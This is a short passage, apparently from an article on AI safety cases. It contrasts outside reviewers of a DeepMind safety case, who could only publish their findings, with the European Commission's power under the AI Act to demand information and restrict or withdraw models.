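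The outcome of a weak case also depends on whether its reviewers can reject it. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had been working closely with DeepMind, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing system description and hazard analysis before continuing. As outsiders, they could only publish their findings, and METR is in much the same position. By contrast, under the AI Act the European Commission can demand information from providers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.
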